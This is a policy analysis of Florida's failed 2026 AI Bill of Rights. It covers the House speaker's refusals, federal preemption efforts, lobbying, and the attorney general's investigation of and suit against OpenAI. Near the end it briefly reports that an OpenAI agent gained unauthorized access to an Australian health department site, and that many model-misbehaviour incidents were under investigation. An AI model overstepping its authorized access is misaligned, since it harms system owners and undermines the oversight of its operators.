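Twenty maximum penalties would have exceeded that sum, but penalties under the consumer-protection act go to the state's general fund, not the office. Six people also could not have monitored every Florida business with a chatbot on its website. They would probably have relied on complaints and focused on a few large companies, sparing most small shops but leaving the notice rule largely unenforced.

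## Why the House did not take up the bill, January to March 2026

Speaker Daniel Perez never let the House vote on the AI Bill of Rights during the regular session. His public reason was that the federal government, not Florida, should regulate AI. Others blamed his feud with DeSantis, pressure from the White House or the AI industry's money. Some evidence supports each of these explanations, but more supports Perez's own, which he first gave in December 2025.

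### The December hearings

On November 18, 2025, a month before Leek filed the bill, Perez told House subcommittee leaders to spend the week of December 8 on AI. In his memo, quoted in WFSU's *The Florida House will take a deep dive into artificial intelligence* (2025), he acknowledged that AI could harm "emotionally vulnerable users". He also warned that hasty laws can have lasting consequences, and gave social media as an example. By then Florida had been defending HB 3, its social media law, in court for more than a year.

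The House had already tried to have the state study AI's effect on jobs. In April 2025 the legislature passed a bill, with one dissenting vote, requiring the state's commerce department to do the study, but DeSantis vetoed it in June.

The House scheduled 14 hearings over three days for "Artificial Intelligence Week," on subjects from farming and emergency management to health care and criminal justice. The Florida Phoenix's *'AI Week' crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025) reported that members meant to explore AI, not set policy, which they thought was Washington's job. Perez's spokeswoman told reporters not to expect a big regulatory bill to follow, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay.

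President Trump overshadowed the hearings. He announced that Monday that he would sign an order giving AI companies "One Rulebook", and he signed it on Thursday, the last day of the hearings.

### Executive Order 14365

In the order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. No clause of the order voids a state law. It gives federal officials these tasks instead:

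- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court, for instance because they regulate interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. As far as federal law allowed, states with such laws would lose some of the money left in a federal broadband program, the part meant for things other than building networks.
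- Federal agencies had to consider withholding other discretionary grants from states that passed conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Trump made exceptions only to the last of these. The draft statute could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The advisers could exempt other topics later.

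DeSantis relied on these exceptions when he said in December that the order "doesn't prevent child safety" laws. That was true of the planned statute, but the exceptions did not bind the task force or apply to the broadband money. Under the order's wording, the Justice Department could have sued Florida over its rules for children. Florida would have had to trust David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, who had said the administration would not challenge child safety laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI*.

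The threat to Florida was not immediate, because the state could not have been penalized for a bill that only the Senate had passed. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) pointed out that the commerce secretary's list was to cover laws, not pending bills. The list was due on March 11, two days before the legislative session ended.

### From the committee referrals to March 13

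Representative Rizo's HB 1395 had to clear four House panels, and none of them heard it. Sending a bill to that many panels has historically been a sign that House leaders oppose it, according to the News Service of Florida's *DeSantis, state House of Representatives differ on AI legislation*.

Perez did not rule the bill out at first. In the week that the Senate Appropriations Committee approved SB 482, he said, "I wouldn't say it's a never", and that the House still had time, according to ClickOrlando's *'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights' frozen in Florida House* (2026). About a week later, Rizo said the bill would not get a hearing. According to WPTV's *Florida AI 'Bill of Rights' appears unlikely to pass this year*, Rizo said the speaker saw no real need for the bill but thought it could use some changes, especially on students. This differs from the reason Perez gave in public,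 because it would be odd for him to have changes in mind if he believed that states should stay out of AI altogether.

The Senate also delayed SB 482, scheduling it for February 25 and then holding it over that day and the next, according to the Florida Senate's official history. The history doesn't include a reason, but Senator Grall had just challenged Leek's school rules, which probably explains at least some of the delay.

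The Senate passed the bill 35–2 on March 4, although senators knew the House would not act. Perez had told reporters earlier that day that a bill that had not moved in the House was "not going to be brought up at this time". He was answering a question about a medical freedom bill, but Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis' AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*, took the answer to cover every stalled bill. Perez added that the House and the White House were "on the same page" on AI. On the Senate floor, Leek spoke of an "inherent evilness" in letting a machine sustain a relationship that its user believes is real.

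The House received the bill on March 5 and left it in messages, and the bill died when the session ended on March 13. DeSantis told reporters that day that he was "committed to seeing the policies ultimately prevail", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026).

It is hard to guess how the House would have voted. The Senate's margin suggests the bill could have attracted wide support, but the House's Democratic leader, Fentrice Driskell, shared some of Perez's doubts.

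### The White House framework of March 20

A week after the bill died, the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered in December. They do not bind Congress or the states (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). They came too late to affect the regular session, but they made clearer which parts of Florida's bill the administration could accept.

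The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, penalize developers for other people's illegal use of their models, or unduly burden people for using AI to do something that would be legal without it. But states would keep their zoning powers, their control over their own use of AI, and their "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children".

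The last exception is narrower, or at least less clear, than the one in the December order. The ban on child sexual abuse material is a generally applicable law because it applies whether a person used a camera or an AI model. Florida's rules on companion chatbots applied only to AI. The state could have argued that the words "particular laws to protect children" covered those rules, and a company could have replied that even laws to protect children have to be generally applicable.

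The table compares the Senate-passed bill with both documents. Several entries are judgments, because no court has interpreted either text and Congress could choose different words.

| Part of the Florida bill | Within the December order's exceptions? | Within the March framework's exceptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Minors and companion chatbots | Yes, as child safety | Unclear, because the rules applied only to AI |
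| Notices from bots | No | Possibly, as consumer protection |
| Personal data | No | Probably not, because the rule singled out AI companies |
| AI-made likenesses | No | Unclear; Congress was to consider a federal law |
| AI in public schools | Yes, as a state's own use of AI | Yes, as public education |
| AI in private schools | Only if it counts as child safety | Unclear |
| Government contracts | Yes, as procurement | Yes, as procurement |

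The notices carried an extra risk under the December order. The commerce secretary's list had to include laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and a company could have argued that requiring an hourly reminder did that. The likeness rule was safer than it looks in the table. Florida already bars advertisers from using a person's likeness without consent, so the bill would not have banned doing anything with AI that was legal to do without it.

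The House could have passed a bill with only the rules on contracts, public schools and children. That bill would have stayed within the exceptions Trump set in December, though companies could still have challenged it in court.

The White House also wanted some of the same protections for children as DeSantis. It asked Congress to give parents control over screen time and accounts, and to require age checks, which could be as simple as a parent vouching for a child's age. It wanted AI services likely to be used by minors to include features that reduce the risk of self-harm, whereas Florida's bill relied mainly on alerts to parents. But the White House warned Congress against vague content standards and "open-ended liability", and preferred one national law.

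### Perez's argument for waiting

Perez made his case in parts across his interviews. He argued, roughly, that AI is a national matter, that fifty sets of state rules would burden it, and that the president has asked states to hold back, so Florida should wait for Washington.

#### AI is a national matter

In December, Perez told the News Service of Florida that states should not get involved in "national technology policy". He said the president had approached AI as a national security issue. The White House later gave a second reason, that AI development crosses state lines.

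DeSantis replied that Florida would be using powers that the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. Orlando Weekly reported that he also doubted his plan would give the Justice Department grounds to sue under the Dormant Commerce Clause. Under that doctrine, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

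Leek conceded more, having already said that sweeping AI regulation should be national. In March he argued for a strong state role on data centers because each one has a location. A companion chatbot has no location in that sense, but its users do. States regulate many products sold nationwide, and SB 482 was about how companies treated people in Florida, not how they trained their models. National security also has little to do with whether a chatbot reminds a child to take a break. It is more relevant to the ban on buying AI from companies tied to China, which Trump's order would have left to Florida anyway.

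#### Fifty sets of rules would be a burden

Perez said in an April television interview that nothing in Trump's order invited states to produce "50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'*, an article by the Miami public radio station WLRN. Driskell, the Democratic leader, also feared that a patchwork of state laws could stifle the technology.

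DeSantis answered that Congress had proposed no rules, so blocking the states would amount to an "AI amnesty". Leek said at a January hearing that the protections would not exist if neither Florida nor Congress acted (CBS News, *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition*). Senate President Ben Albritton praised private innovation and said he would not stand in its way, but thought people had a right to know whether they were talking to a computer (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Unlikely*).

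None of them denied that differing rules cost companies money, but the amount depends on the rule. A company could show Florida's hourly notice to users in every state at almost no cost. Florida's unusual definition of an AI company would have been more expensive, because a business would have needed a lawyer to determine whether the definition covered it. Trump's version of the argument, that a company should not need "50 Approvals", does not fit SB 482, which required no approval before a company released a product.

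#### The president asked states to hold back

DeSantis correctly replied that an executive order cannot by itself preempt state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued the same about this order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

But Perez's argument was about deference to a president of his own party. He told the News Service of Florida that the House should not be "negating the president's opinion", and his spokeswoman said states should not interfere with Trump's ability to lead on AI. Perez had not claimed that the order was binding, so DeSantis's legal argument did not answer his objection, even if it was correct.

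Leek gave a more fitting reply in January, when he said his protections were "in line with what Trump wants". The order's exceptions support him on children and state contracts, though not on personal data. In December, Albritton supported DeSantis's position but wanted to read the order before acting. He read it and still backed the bill. Outside Florida, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in early March that state AI laws were fully consistent with conservative principles.

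#### So Florida should wait

Perez said on March 4 that the White House would act to protect children "at the right time", according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'*. He did not say how long Florida should wait. The US Senate had voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws, so Congress was unlikely to agree quickly on preemption.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, gave The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, another reason not to wait for a federal law. He thought the administration was fighting laws in Republican states because strong ones would put pressure on Congress to pass a stronger federal law. He was guessing about motives, but state laws could plausibly have that effect, since Congress might find it harder to pass a weak standard if it had to take existing protections away from families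 in Florida. If so, by waiting, Perez made it less likely that Congress would pass the protections he wanted.

The House also did not apply Perez's argument to data centers. Both chambers backed a bill to make data centers cover their own utility costs and to preserve local governments' authority over them. Trump's order made an exception for data center infrastructure, but it also made one for child safety. Perez could have argued, as Leek did, that a data center stands in one county while a chatbot is available everywhere. That would explain why the House treated the two bills differently if his main concern was interstate commerce, but not if it was deference to Trump.

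Perez also had an objection that did not depend on the president. In February he said he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech". The data rule in SB 482 partly supported his concern, since it was far too broad. But fixing such problems is part of a committee's job, and Perez's House never gave a committee the chance to fix this one.

### The feud with DeSantis

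Perez and DeSantis had fought for about a year over other matters, including the state budget and property taxes. Perez vowed that the House would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for the governor, according to FOX 13's *Florida AI legislation update*. Caputo also described the AI bill as another casualty of the relationship between the House and Senate, which was so tense that budget talks had made little progress.

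The feud is well documented, but its effect on this bill is an inference. It could explain why Perez was willing to let one of the governor's priorities die without a hearing. It does not explain why HB 659, a chatbot bill by Democrat Christine Hunschofsky, stalled in the House too, or why the House backed data center limits that DeSantis also wanted.

People questioned DeSantis's motives too. An unnamed Republican operative told the Washington Examiner that DeSantis was preparing to run for president in 2028. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, told Bloomberg Government that DeSantis might want to distance himself from Trump, but that the policies were also popular with voters.

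### Contact from the White House

In February, The Daily Signal cited unnamed sources in reporting that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. Another unnamed source, close to the House leadership, said Perez had opposed the bill before he heard from the White House.

A White House official replied that the administration supports AI regulation that protects minors and called any reporting to the contrary "fatally flawed". In a separate statement to the Washington Examiner, an official said the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections. Neither statement denies that anyone called Perez, and officials could have objected to the bill's data rules without opposing its protections for children.

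Later articles repeated the claim, and Caputo credited it to The Daily Signal, so they should not count as separate confirmation. The claim is more believable because the White House sent a letter to Utah that same month calling an AI transparency bill "unfixable". The Daily Signal and the Washington Examiner both obtained that letter, but no comparable document has appeared for Florida.

*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, as saying that people at a "choke point", such as Florida's speaker, "get cowed and intimidated". Intimidation was probably not the main reason, because Perez publicly opposed state regulation in December, at least two months before the reported contact came to light. The contact may have hardened his position.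 His public comments became firmer between mid-February and March 4, but the approaching end of the session could also explain that.

### Industry lobbying and campaign money

The best-documented lobbying is a January letter to the Senate from the CCIA, a trade group. The Senate passed the bill anyway. Perez's complaint about a patchwork of state laws resembles the CCIA's, but Trump and Driskell made it too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the industry persuaded him.

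DeSantis made the accusation himself in April, saying voters would ask why the House was "siding with big tech", according to Route Fifty's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). After the bill failed a second time, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, praised Perez in *Profile in Courage* (2026). The praise shows that opponents of regulation liked his decision, but not that they caused it.

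The campaign money went to a different politician, Byron Donalds, a US representative and the favored Republican candidate for governor. WLRN reported in April that he had received $5 million in March from Leading the Future, a national pro-AI political committee that favors light regulation. Its main funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

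The $5 million was a spending pledge from February, not a donation to Donalds. On March 4, the day of the Senate vote, Leading the Future gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a separate committee led by Sarasota County's property appraiser. That committee spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, according to WUSF's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). In July, Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) reported that Leading the Future did not answer a reporter's question about what had happened to the rest of the pledge.

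Donalds had no vote in the Florida House and no formal say over its agenda. The money could still have mattered indirectly if it made Florida Republicans think that supporting regulation would hurt them in later races. But there is no public evidence that it influenced Perez, who had taken his position before Leading the Future made the pledge.

The money does not seem to have bought a firm commitment from Donalds either. In June he said that states needed to lead on AI rules and that he would look at the AI Bill of Rights again if he became governor, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). By August, Public First Action, a rival group that wants stricter AI rules, was also paying for ads for him. Each side had spent more than $2 million and claimed that he agreed with it, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs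 Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026).

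## The special session of April 2026

When the AI Bill of Rights died on March 13, the legislature already had a special session scheduled for April 20 to 24. DeSantis had called it in January only to redraw Florida's congressional districts. The state constitution lets legislators add a subject themselves only if two-thirds of the members of each chamber agree. Perez's House was very unlikely to do that for AI, so a second attempt depended on the governor.

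On April 15 DeSantis issued a new proclamation, printed in the Florida Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026), that moved the session to April 28 through May 1 and added two subjects. One was "medical freedom", meaning a bill to let parents exempt schoolchildren from vaccine requirements on grounds of conscience and to let pharmacists sell the drug ivermectin without a prescription. The other was protecting Floridians from the dangers of AI, "including an AI Bill of Rights".

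The proclamation asked for a medical freedom bill "similar to" the one the Senate had passed in March, but it set no such limit on an AI bill, so the Senate could have written a narrower one. Instead, Albritton (2026) told senators in a memo that day, *Special Session Update and Planning*, that Jason Brodeur, the Senate's president pro tempore, would file legislation identical to SB 482.

Neither DeSantis nor Leek seems to have explained publicly why the House might be more willing than in March. The White House had published its framework since then, but that gave Perez at least as much support as it gave them. DeSantis's remarks in April suggest that he was counting on pressure from voters. He brought up the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and warned that people would ask why the House was siding with big tech. All 120 House seats were up for election in November, so this was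 a reasonable strategy. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) described the session beforehand as a test of his influence in Florida.

### The WLRN report

On April 21, a week before the session, WLRN published an article by Liv Caputo of the Florida Phoenix about the bill. Caputo attributed its first failure to a House that was "staunchly opposed to most DeSantis ideas" under Perez.

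She correctly thought the second attempt was unlikely to succeed. She cited Perez's preference for federal regulation, President Trump's order, the White House's contact with Perez and a pro-AI committee's $5 million for Byron Donalds. The last two are weaker evidence than the article suggests, because the report of the contact relied on unnamed sources and Donalds had no vote in the Florida House.

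Her summary of the bill is broadly accurate, but it simplifies several rules. The table compares the summary with the text the Florida Senate passed in March.

| WLRN's summary | The Senate-passed bill |
|---|---|
| Companion chatbots could not speak to minors without parental consent | Minors could not hold accounts without consent, but parents did not have to approve each conversation |
| Companies would have 45 days to fix mistakes | The attorney general's office could grant 45 days or refuse, and a platform that knowingly disregarded a user's age could not get them |
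| Companies could face $50,000 fines | The state could collect up to $50,000 for each violation |
| A platform could owe up to $10,000 to a minor it recklessly admitted without consent | A platform could owe up to $10,000 for any knowing or reckless breach of the rules on minors, such as leaving out the hourly reminders |
| Software used "primarily" by businesses was exempt | A chatbot was exempt if people used it only for customer service, a business's internal work or similar purposes |

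The difference between accounts and conversations would have mattered to parents. If a 12-year-old borrowed her father's phone and talked to the companion chatbot on his account without anyone's consent, the platform probably would not have broken the rule, because the account was his. A parent who had read only the summary might have expected the bill to prevent this.

Caputo mentioned that the attorney general could penalize violations he considered too egregious, so her readers would have understood that the 45 days were not guaranteed. Her simplification of the fine was more serious for companies. A business could read "$50,000 fines" as the most it could lose, when a platform with 200 unlawful accounts might have faced $10 million.

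She also left out the rules on personal data, AI-made likenesses and state contracts. That is understandable in a short news article, but a shop owner who read it would not have known that the bill might apply to her.

### Whether SB 2-D was the same bill

Brodeur filed SB 2-D on April 24. Albritton (2026) told senators in a second memo, *Update Regarding Special Session D Legislation*, that the bill "is identical to the bill the Senate passed off the Floor on March 4".

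The evidence supports him. The bill's official title, which lists its provisions, matches the March title. All 13 sections of Florida law that the bill would have created, amended or reenacted begin on the same pages as in the March text, according to the index on the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026). A word or two could still have changed, but a substantial addition would have shifted the page numbers.

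The only mismatches are in the April analysis by the Florida Senate's staff, who described the same duties, cure period and penalties but summarized the contracting rules differently. They used a different definition of artificial intelligence and limited the ban on renewals to AI contracts, although the bill's title still referred to renewing any "contract with specified entities". The staff had probably reused a description of an earlier draft.

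The Senate kept the same text, including the problems that critics and its own members had found in it. For example, a florist would still have had trouble giving a courier a customer's address. The bill would still have taken effect on July 1, giving companies about two months to prepare instead of nearly four.

Brodeur also filed a linked bill, SB 4-D, to keep information gathered in the attorney general's AI investigations out of public records. The office could have disclosed it for certain purposes during an investigation, and some of it would have stayed confidential afterward, apparently including companies' proprietary information. Companies could have handed over sensitive documents more easily, but the public would have had more trouble checking how the office used its wide discretion over whom to pursue.

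### April 28 and 29

Perez ended the bill's chances before the Senate had voted. On the morning of April 28, he announced that the House would consider only the congressional map, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026).

The Senate met at noon and adjourned at 12:25. In those 25 minutes it swore in a new member, heard the governor's proclamations and passed both AI bills. Albritton had sent SB 2-D to the Rules Committee, which had it on its agenda for 2:00 that afternoon. But the Republican and Democratic leaders, Jim Boyd and Lori Berman, had agreed to skip the committee hearing. By unanimous consent, the Senate withdrew the bill from the committee and gave it a second reading. A two-thirds vote then allowed the third reading and final vote on the same day. As a result, the public could not comment on the bill at a committee hearing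 during the special session.

The official roll call was 37–1, with Senator Erin Grall opposed. Don Gaetz, who had joined her in opposing the bill in March, voted for it although the text had not changed, and his reason is unclear. Leek, who had written the bill and carried it through the regular session, was absent with permission, as was Senator Gruters. SB 4-D passed 33–4, with Gaetz, Grall, Berman and Ileana Garcia opposed.

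Senators' support for the bill was probably weaker than the margin suggests. They knew that the House would not act, so a senator with doubts about the data rules could vote yes with little risk that those rules would become law.

Brodeur told the Senate that the bill's principles, such as "parents should know what their children are using", were as familiar as its text. Grall replied that the bill would mislead those parents. In a speech reported in *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026), she called the opt-out for school software "permissive" and said legislators were doing "more harm than good" if people believed the state had protected them when it had not.

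She had a point about the list of rights, since the bill did nothing to back up several of them. Her larger claim, that the bill would do more harm than good, is harder to accept. For that to be true, parents would have to relax their own supervision enough to outweigh the benefits of consent, time limits and self-harm alerts, and she offered no evidence that they would.

The House received SB 2-D that day and referred it to the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, where Representative Rizo's HB 1395 had stalled. The bill died there on April 29, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026). It got further than SB 482, which never reached a House committee, but this made no practical difference. The bill history doesn't include a reason for the date, which was two days before the session's scheduled end, but the legislature had probably finished early.

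#### Perez's explanation

Perez said the House left out AI and vaccines because nobody had filed a bill on either subject before the session began, according to The Floridian's *'Political Shenanigans'*.

Taken literally, Perez's statement was wrong, because Brodeur had filed SB 2-D four days earlier, though Perez may have meant House bills. DeSantis complained that no House member had filed a bill on either subject since April 15. But the House could have voted on the Senate's bill without filing its own, and any member could have filed one if the speaker had wanted it.

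He was more direct with reporters after the floor session, saying that the House was "fairly clear on our position" and that he felt confident about not moving on either issue (WGCU, 2026). The lack of a House bill was therefore more a result of his opposition than a reason for it.

### Reactions

DeSantis responded on X by accusing the House of "political shenanigans" and of giving in to the "Big Tech cartel" and the "medical industrial complex". He added that it would be interesting to see House members campaign as "Big Tech enthusiasts", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis frustrated after state House speaker denies consideration* (2026). He did not address Perez's argument that AI regulation should be left to the federal government.

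Some of the bill's other supporters were harsher, calling tech billionaires "the new digital Epsteins" in a video quoted by the Miami Herald and asking whether legislators would vote for the billionaires or for "us". That seems a poor way to persuade House members who objected to states writing their own rules or worried about the bill's effect on small businesses.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had prepared a calmer briefing for legislators, *The AI Bill of Rights* (2026). It condensed the proposal into six rights in plain language and listed the House floor as the next step for SB 482, although that bill had died in March. Parents' groups do not seem to have responded publicly to the House's decision, even though parents such as Megan Garcia had been central to DeSantis's case.

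On the other side, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised Perez for holding out. In a statement on April 27, the day before the vote, the CCIA objected that the bill lacked "clear standards tied to specific harms." It also raised privacy and free expression concerns and repeated its earlier complaint about a patchwork of state rules. The objection about specific harms fits the data rules well but the companion chatbot rules less well, since alerts about self-harm address a specific danger.

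### What was different from March

In March, SB 482 reached the House eight days before the session ended. Perez could have blamed a lack of time, but he said only that the bill would not come up "at this time". In April the House received the same text on the first day of a special session that the governor had called partly to consider it. Members had had seven weeks to read it, and the House found time in the four-day session for a new congressional map. A lack of time therefore cannot explain the second refusal, and is less likely to have been the real reason for the first.

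Perez's view that Washington should regulate AI could not explain why he also refused the vaccine bill, because Florida sets its own vaccine requirements for schools. His feud with DeSantis could explain both refusals. But Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (2026) reports that the House did take up the governor's map, which would create four more Republican-leaning seats. Perez was therefore not simply rejecting whatever DeSantis sent him, and he or his members may have disliked each bill for its own reasons.

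Rizo had filed a House companion bill for the regular session, but in April neither he nor any other House member sponsored the proposal, even though DeSantis had put AI on the agenda and applied public pressure. Other House Republicans may have agreed with Perez or may have thought it pointless to cross him, and without a vote there is no way to tell which.

The Senate could have tested Perez's objection by sending him only the parts of the bill that fit the exceptions in Trump's December order. Perez would have had a harder time citing the president against those parts. Passing the March text again was faster because senators had already debated it, but it gave the House no new reason to agree.

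When Perez spoke to the press on April 28, Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to replace him as speaker, stood beside him. Garrison had become speaker by November, when he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI as urgent (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*).

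## Florida after the bill failed, May to December 2026

Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI before SB 2-D died on April 29. He sued the company in June and proposed criminal penalties for AI companies in September. The FSU College of Law observed after the regular session that the failure of SB 482 left Florida without a comprehensive AI statute. But Uthmeier still had the state's criminal code and consumer-protection act, and he used both against OpenAI. The bill might not have covered the company's product, ChatGPT.

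### The new felony

DeSantis signed HB 1159 in March 2026, the month SB 482 died. The law made it a second-degree felony to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Second-degree felonies in Florida carry up to 15 years in prison.

Prosecutors had already been bringing such cases. One offender received a 135-year sentence for possessing abuse material, some of it made with AI, and another faced 100 charges, 46 of them over AI-generated material. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports both cases and describes HB 1159 as increasing the penalty.

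The House passed HB 1159 under the same speaker who thought Washington should regulate AI. The two positions are compatible because HB 1159 raised the penalty for something almost everyone already considered a crime. It targeted the people who make the images, whereas SB 482 would have regulated how companies run their products.

### The criminal investigation of OpenAI

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI in early April and made it a criminal investigation two weeks later (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). Prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman in the Florida State University shooting. The shooting, on April 17, 2025, killed two people and wounded six.

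In the hours and minutes before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention. *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026) reports that Uthmeier faulted ChatGPT for providing specific information and OpenAI for not alerting the police. In April, Uthmeier's office widened the investigation to the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students. The suspect in that case allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot.

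Under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Attorney General Uthmeier said when he announced the criminal investigation. Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to charge OpenAI or someone who works there. Florida courts also require that the helper intended the crime to happen, but Uthmeier did not mention this in his announcement.

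The subpoena seems designed to find out who at OpenAI knew what. It demanded:

- all policies and training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others
- the same for cooperation with the police, including when to report a possible crime
- organizational charts and lists of the employees working on ChatGPT for three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting
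- everything OpenAI had released publicly about the shooting

These records could show that managers ignored a rule for dangerous conversations or that they had no such rule. They are less likely to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting.

OpenAI responded in April with a statement on "community safety", in which it promised to act on serious risks while balancing privacy and civil liberties. That balance is difficult because a student writing a paper might also ask how Florida punishes school shooters, and a company that reported every such question would report many innocent people to the police. Ikner's questions were more alarming taken together, especially so close to the attack, but a person or an automated system at OpenAI would have had to connect them within hours.

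DeSantis cited the FSU shooting in April to press for the AI Bill of Rights. The bill would have done little to prevent the attack, because its alerts would have gone only to the parents of minors and Ikner was 20.

The investigation was still open on September 8, when Uthmeier said his office was looking into how much OpenAI's executives had known and done about the chatbot's behavior.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

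On June 1, Uthmeier's office filed a civil suit in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suit has ten counts, according to PPC Land (2026), including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and violations of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The state wants damages, OpenAI's profits from the alleged wrongs, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and up to $10,000 per violation, a fifth of the maximum in SB 482.

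The state's main theory is that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was neither. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the company assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and advertised it for running a farm and managing health care without disclosing in those advertisements that it makes mistakes. The office also alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

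The claims about children look stronger than the ones about farming. A promise to parents that a product is safe for teenagers is specific enough to test, but courts often treat boasts such as Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" as sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes literally. The state also accuses OpenAI of letting minors become addicted with "no parental oversight". OpenAI does offer parental controls, so the state will probably have to show that they don't work or that children can easily avoid them.

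Part of the complaint resembles SB 482's definition of a companion chatbot. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024. It was on by default, and the state alleges that it lets the system tailor its replies and simulate a "personal" connection. That covers two of the bill's three tests. The third is asking unprompted emotional questions, and the complaint comes close to it by alleging that ChatGPT often prompts people to reveal private information. If the bill had passed, OpenAI would have struggled to persuade this attorney general that ChatGPT was only a work tool.

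#### The dispute over which court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it was in July, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state had tried to avoid federal court by bringing only Florida claims. Its complaint cites federal statutes only as evidence of what counts as unfair. One of them is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before a website collects personal information from a child under 13.

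The federal court sent the case back to state court in September because it lacked jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over a subject so fully that even a claim under state law counts as federal. The ruling settled only which court should hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims.

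#### The request for an injunction

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. While the case continues, the order would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

The motion relies heavily on recent security failures, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face, attempted hacks of US government websites and an OpenAI agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). It also cites a report by Walker and Lotz's outlet that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved. Most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused real-world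 harm.

A judge should treat the two requests differently. The request about minors follows from the lawsuit's allegations that OpenAI misled parents and collected young children's data. It goes further than SB 482, which would have let a 15-year-old use a companion chatbot with a parent's consent. But a judge could grant a narrower version, such as barring children under 13 from having accounts without a parent's consent.

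The request about developing models is much harder to justify under a consumer-protection law. OpenAI trains its models outside Florida for users worldwide, and an unreleased model has not yet deceived any Floridian. The security incidents are good evidence that OpenAI struggles to control its systems, and they may undercut its claims about safety, but they do not show why a court in Highlands County should supervise its research.

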